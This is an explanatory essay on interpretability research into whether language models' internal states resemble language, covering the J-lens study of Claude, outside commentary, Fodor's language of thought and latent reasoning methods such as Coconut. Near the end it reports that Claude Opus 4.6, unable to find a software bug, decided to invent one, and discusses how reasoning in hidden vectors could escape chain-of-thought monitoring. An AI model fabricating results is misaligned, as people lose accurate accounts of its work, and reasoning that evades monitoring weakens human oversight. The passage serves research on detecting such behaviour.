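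Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worries that the multilingual result may be partly spurious. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably point in similar directions, so changing one also changes the other. English tokens may also have longer vectors, which would put them at the top of the list more often. On balance, he still thinks Claude represents things in English by default, but he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

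Nanda's team repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, and reproduced the multilingual results. They also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous English sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognised this sentence as a pun, but when the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, its response praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English models have similar states that a lens cannot show because English has no single token for them. If so, the language of a lens's readout depends partly on the tokenizer.

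### Parts and rules

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner code that is structured like sentences but need not be a spoken language. In such a code, the thought that the dog chased the cat contains a symbol for the dog and one for the cat, and their arrangement determines which chased which. Anyone who can think this thought can also think that the cat chased the dog, because the two thoughts have the same parts. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks give no reason to expect this ability.

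A code in Fodor's sense has parts that can be used in different combinations, and the arrangement of those parts affects what the whole means. Finding English words in the middle layers doesn't show that a model has such a code, because a list of words has no grammar.

Some computations inside language models look quite unlike this. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a corkscrew. The vector for a number $a$ is approximately a linear function of

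$$\Big(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \dots\Big) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each $T$ gives a circle on which the numbers repeat after $T$ steps, so a model can add by rotating around the circle. On the circle for $T = 10$, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees, and adding 5 rotates it another 180 degrees, to 432. This is the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of 12.

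*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, describes another such case. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters the current line contains. The model represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions of the activation space. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left and whether the next word fits.

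Points on a curve and rotations of a circle don't resemble sentences or grammar. These findings rule out the claim that everything in a language model consists of discrete symbols, but they don't rule out combinatorial structure. A model can use curves for counting and a different kind of representation for who chased whom.

Vectors can also encode combinations exactly. In a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, each role has its own transformation. In a simple version, if $d$ and $c$ are the vectors for the dog and the cat, then

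$$h = R_{\text{chaser}}\,d + R_{\text{chased}}\,c$$

Let the vector for "dog" be $d = (1,0)$ and the vector for "cat" be $c = (0,1)$. Suppose $R_{\text{chaser}}$ puts a word's two numbers in the first two places of a four-number vector, and $R_{\text{chased}}$ puts them in the last two. "The dog chased the cat" is then $(1,0,0,1)$, and "the cat chased the dog" is $(0,1,1,0)$. Without the roles, adding $d$ and $c$ would give $(1,1)$ for both sentences. A role could also be filled by something continuous, such as a number on a helix, so researchers can't tell whether a model combines its parts by rules just by finding that the parts are continuous.

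There is good evidence that parts are reusable, which is the first condition. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that ask for different facts about a country, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". When they swapped the vector for France with the vector for China, in the same way each time, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such uses of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. One explanation they offer is that the model computes with small numbers in some other format, which the helix would fit.

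The model also combines parts in steps. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap worked 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the number, and that the swap doesn't work just because the vector for "spider" contains some "8".

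Opus 4.5 also seems to do arithmetic in the order the brackets require. When the model was given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 highest about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only at the end.

Nanda found these results convincing, but his team could not reproduce all of them in Qwen. The arithmetic experiment failed, which he thinks may be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. In the two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. He suspects that the questions were too easy, because the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris may be related by simple addition. The model could then reach the right answer without working through two steps.

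Evidence for the second condition is much weaker. The J-lens returns an unordered list, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. They think the model may assign roles that the lens can't detect. In another of the outside responses, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

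In the J-lens readouts, a few tokens have very high scores and the rest have low ones. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that one would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they compare it with the "quasi-symbolic language of thought" they attribute to humans. But an unordered collection of concepts would produce equally uneven scores, so the pattern isn't evidence of a grammar.

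Language models can usually identify who chased whom, so their activations must encode this in some form. These experiments leave open whether a model does so with a general rule that works for any two animals or with many narrower rules. Researchers could test this by finding the change in activations that turns the representation of "the dog chased the cat" into that of "the cat chased the dog", then applying the same change to sentences about unfamiliar pairs.

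### What the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens to find representations that a model is ready to verbalise. They call the part of the activation space that these make up the J-space. Defining it takes some care, because there are more tokens than dimensions. If any number of J-lens vectors were allowed, they could probably add up to almost any activation. The definition therefore allows only a few at a time, usually at most 25, and only in positive amounts:

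$$h = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i}_{\text{J-space part}} + \text{remainder}, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\; k \le 25$$

The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation at any layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens finds almost nothing meaningful, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token. In the layers between, about 25 vectors are typically active at once, but they don't amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, counting all layers together.

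This small part has a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space part and the remainder, then replaced one or the other with the matching part from a different item. They did the same with the intermediate step in two-step questions. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's five most probable outputs, and how often the answer to the two-step question changed as predicted.

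| What they swapped | New item named | Two-step answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder makes up most of each representation, about 93 per cent in the first experiment. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

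Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space in general. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, but spared those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. The table compares tasks on which Sonnet 4.5 stayed near its normal performance with tasks on which it fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Little affected | Much worse |
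|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions without choices |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Analogies and decoding a cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translation and summaries |
| Finding the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

The model still wrote fluently and predicted most words of ordinary text as before. The predictions that changed had usually depended on something it had to infer from the context, such as a botanist's nationality. It also used much less language about feelings when describing both its own processing and a person waiting by the phone for bad news.

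The model can therefore judge and produce grammatical text without the representations it can most readily name. Most features outside the J-space concern low-level syntax and bookkeeping. In one test, the model continued a passage with an adjective, as the sentence required, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech. The activations are language-like both in handling grammar and in holding content the model can report, but these are largely properties of different parts of the activations.

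Two more experiments show the same separation within a single quantity. In a passage written in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

The other experiment also involved line length. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for just the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The model apparently has the count in a wordless form and produces a version it can put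 into words when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of human consciousness in which selected information becomes available to many processes in the brain. They describe the tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic, but admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. It is not obvious, for instance, why choosing among four answers should be automatic and recalling a trivia answer should not. They suggest defining "automatic" as not needing the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it.

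Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, call the study a landmark. They also list ways the model differs from the brain, including that it has no body, no lasting memories of past conversations, and no activity that loops back and sustains itself. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. They point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it is less surprising that these directions influence much of the model. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and regards the J-space as an approximation of it. In his team's replication, swapping words shifted Qwen's reports in the expected direction, but the effect was weaker.

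The study takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons why this working memory is made of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to store results in a form close to the vocabulary. Its input, unlike a person's, also consists largely of tokens. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If so, the input and output format influences which representations are easiest for a model to use, without restricting it to words.

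A simpler reason is that the researchers searched with a list of words. Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from whatever true workspace it approximates, whose concepts may not match tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each have a vector but may share one concept, while "sheepdog" may have a concept but no token of its own. The swaps show that many nameable directions matter, but they can't rule out that unnameable ones do too.

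Even when a model can report an internal state, that state may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. According to Nanda, the J-lens finds the variables in a computation but provides little information about the procedure that produces them.

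### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text then stores the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. A model could also pass such results forward as vectors without writing them down.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a model that does this, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. During its reasoning, Coconut skips the choice of a token and takes its own final activation as the next input:

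$$\text{next input} = h_{\text{final}} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \text{next input} = E_{\text{chosen token}}$$

Reasoning in vectors could let a model keep several options open instead of committing to one step with each token. Researchers trained GPT-2 with a method called Coconut, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. Coconut got about 97 per cent right on logic puzzles that require searching a network of statements, compared with about 78 per cent for written reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics, scoring about 34 per cent against 43 for written reasoning.

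Most of the gain on the puzzles may come from the training schedule rather than from thinking without words. In a control from the same paper, a model trained on the same schedule, but with meaningless filler tokens in place of the vectors, did almost as well. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) later reported that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers, and that the method encouraged shortcuts. So Coconut shows that a model can reason without writing, but not that its vectors contain a better form of reasoning.

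When a model reasons internally instead of in writing, people who want to check its reasoning have no text to read. Writing out difficult reasoning helps today's models considerably, because each pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Nanda expects this benefit to shrink as larger models do more within one pass, and thinks that monitoring models by reading their chains of thought will not work forever.

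The J-lens could replace part of what is lost. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The lens returned "panic" where the plan changed, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. But Gurnee and colleagues would not rely on the lens alone, because a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the J-space, and the lens might not clearly show a plan whose central idea has no single-token name.

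Models trained to reason in vectors may be even harder to interpret. A lens relies on directions that correspond to words, and Nanda warns that long training on hidden reasoning could make the representations drift away from those directions. The lens might then produce a list of plausible words that no longer matches what the model is doing.

### A verdict on each sense

Language models are language-like in the first sense, because grammatical information is present through most of their layers. The probes don't show, though, how much of that information the layers compute and how much carries over from the input.

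A language model's internal computation only partly resembles language. Different languages share representations in the middle layers, and these tend to be closest to the language that dominated training. In the models tested most, the shared representations therefore lean towards English, but the models don't compute in English.

It is undecided whether the representations have the structure of Fodor's language of thought. Models reuse parts and combine them in steps, which is compatible with their representing numbers as curves. Evidence is missing that they represent roles using a general rule for who does what to whom.

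The fourth sense applies to a small but influential part of the activations in the Claude models, and evidence from Qwen partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs that part to state how long a line is, but not to break the line in the right place.
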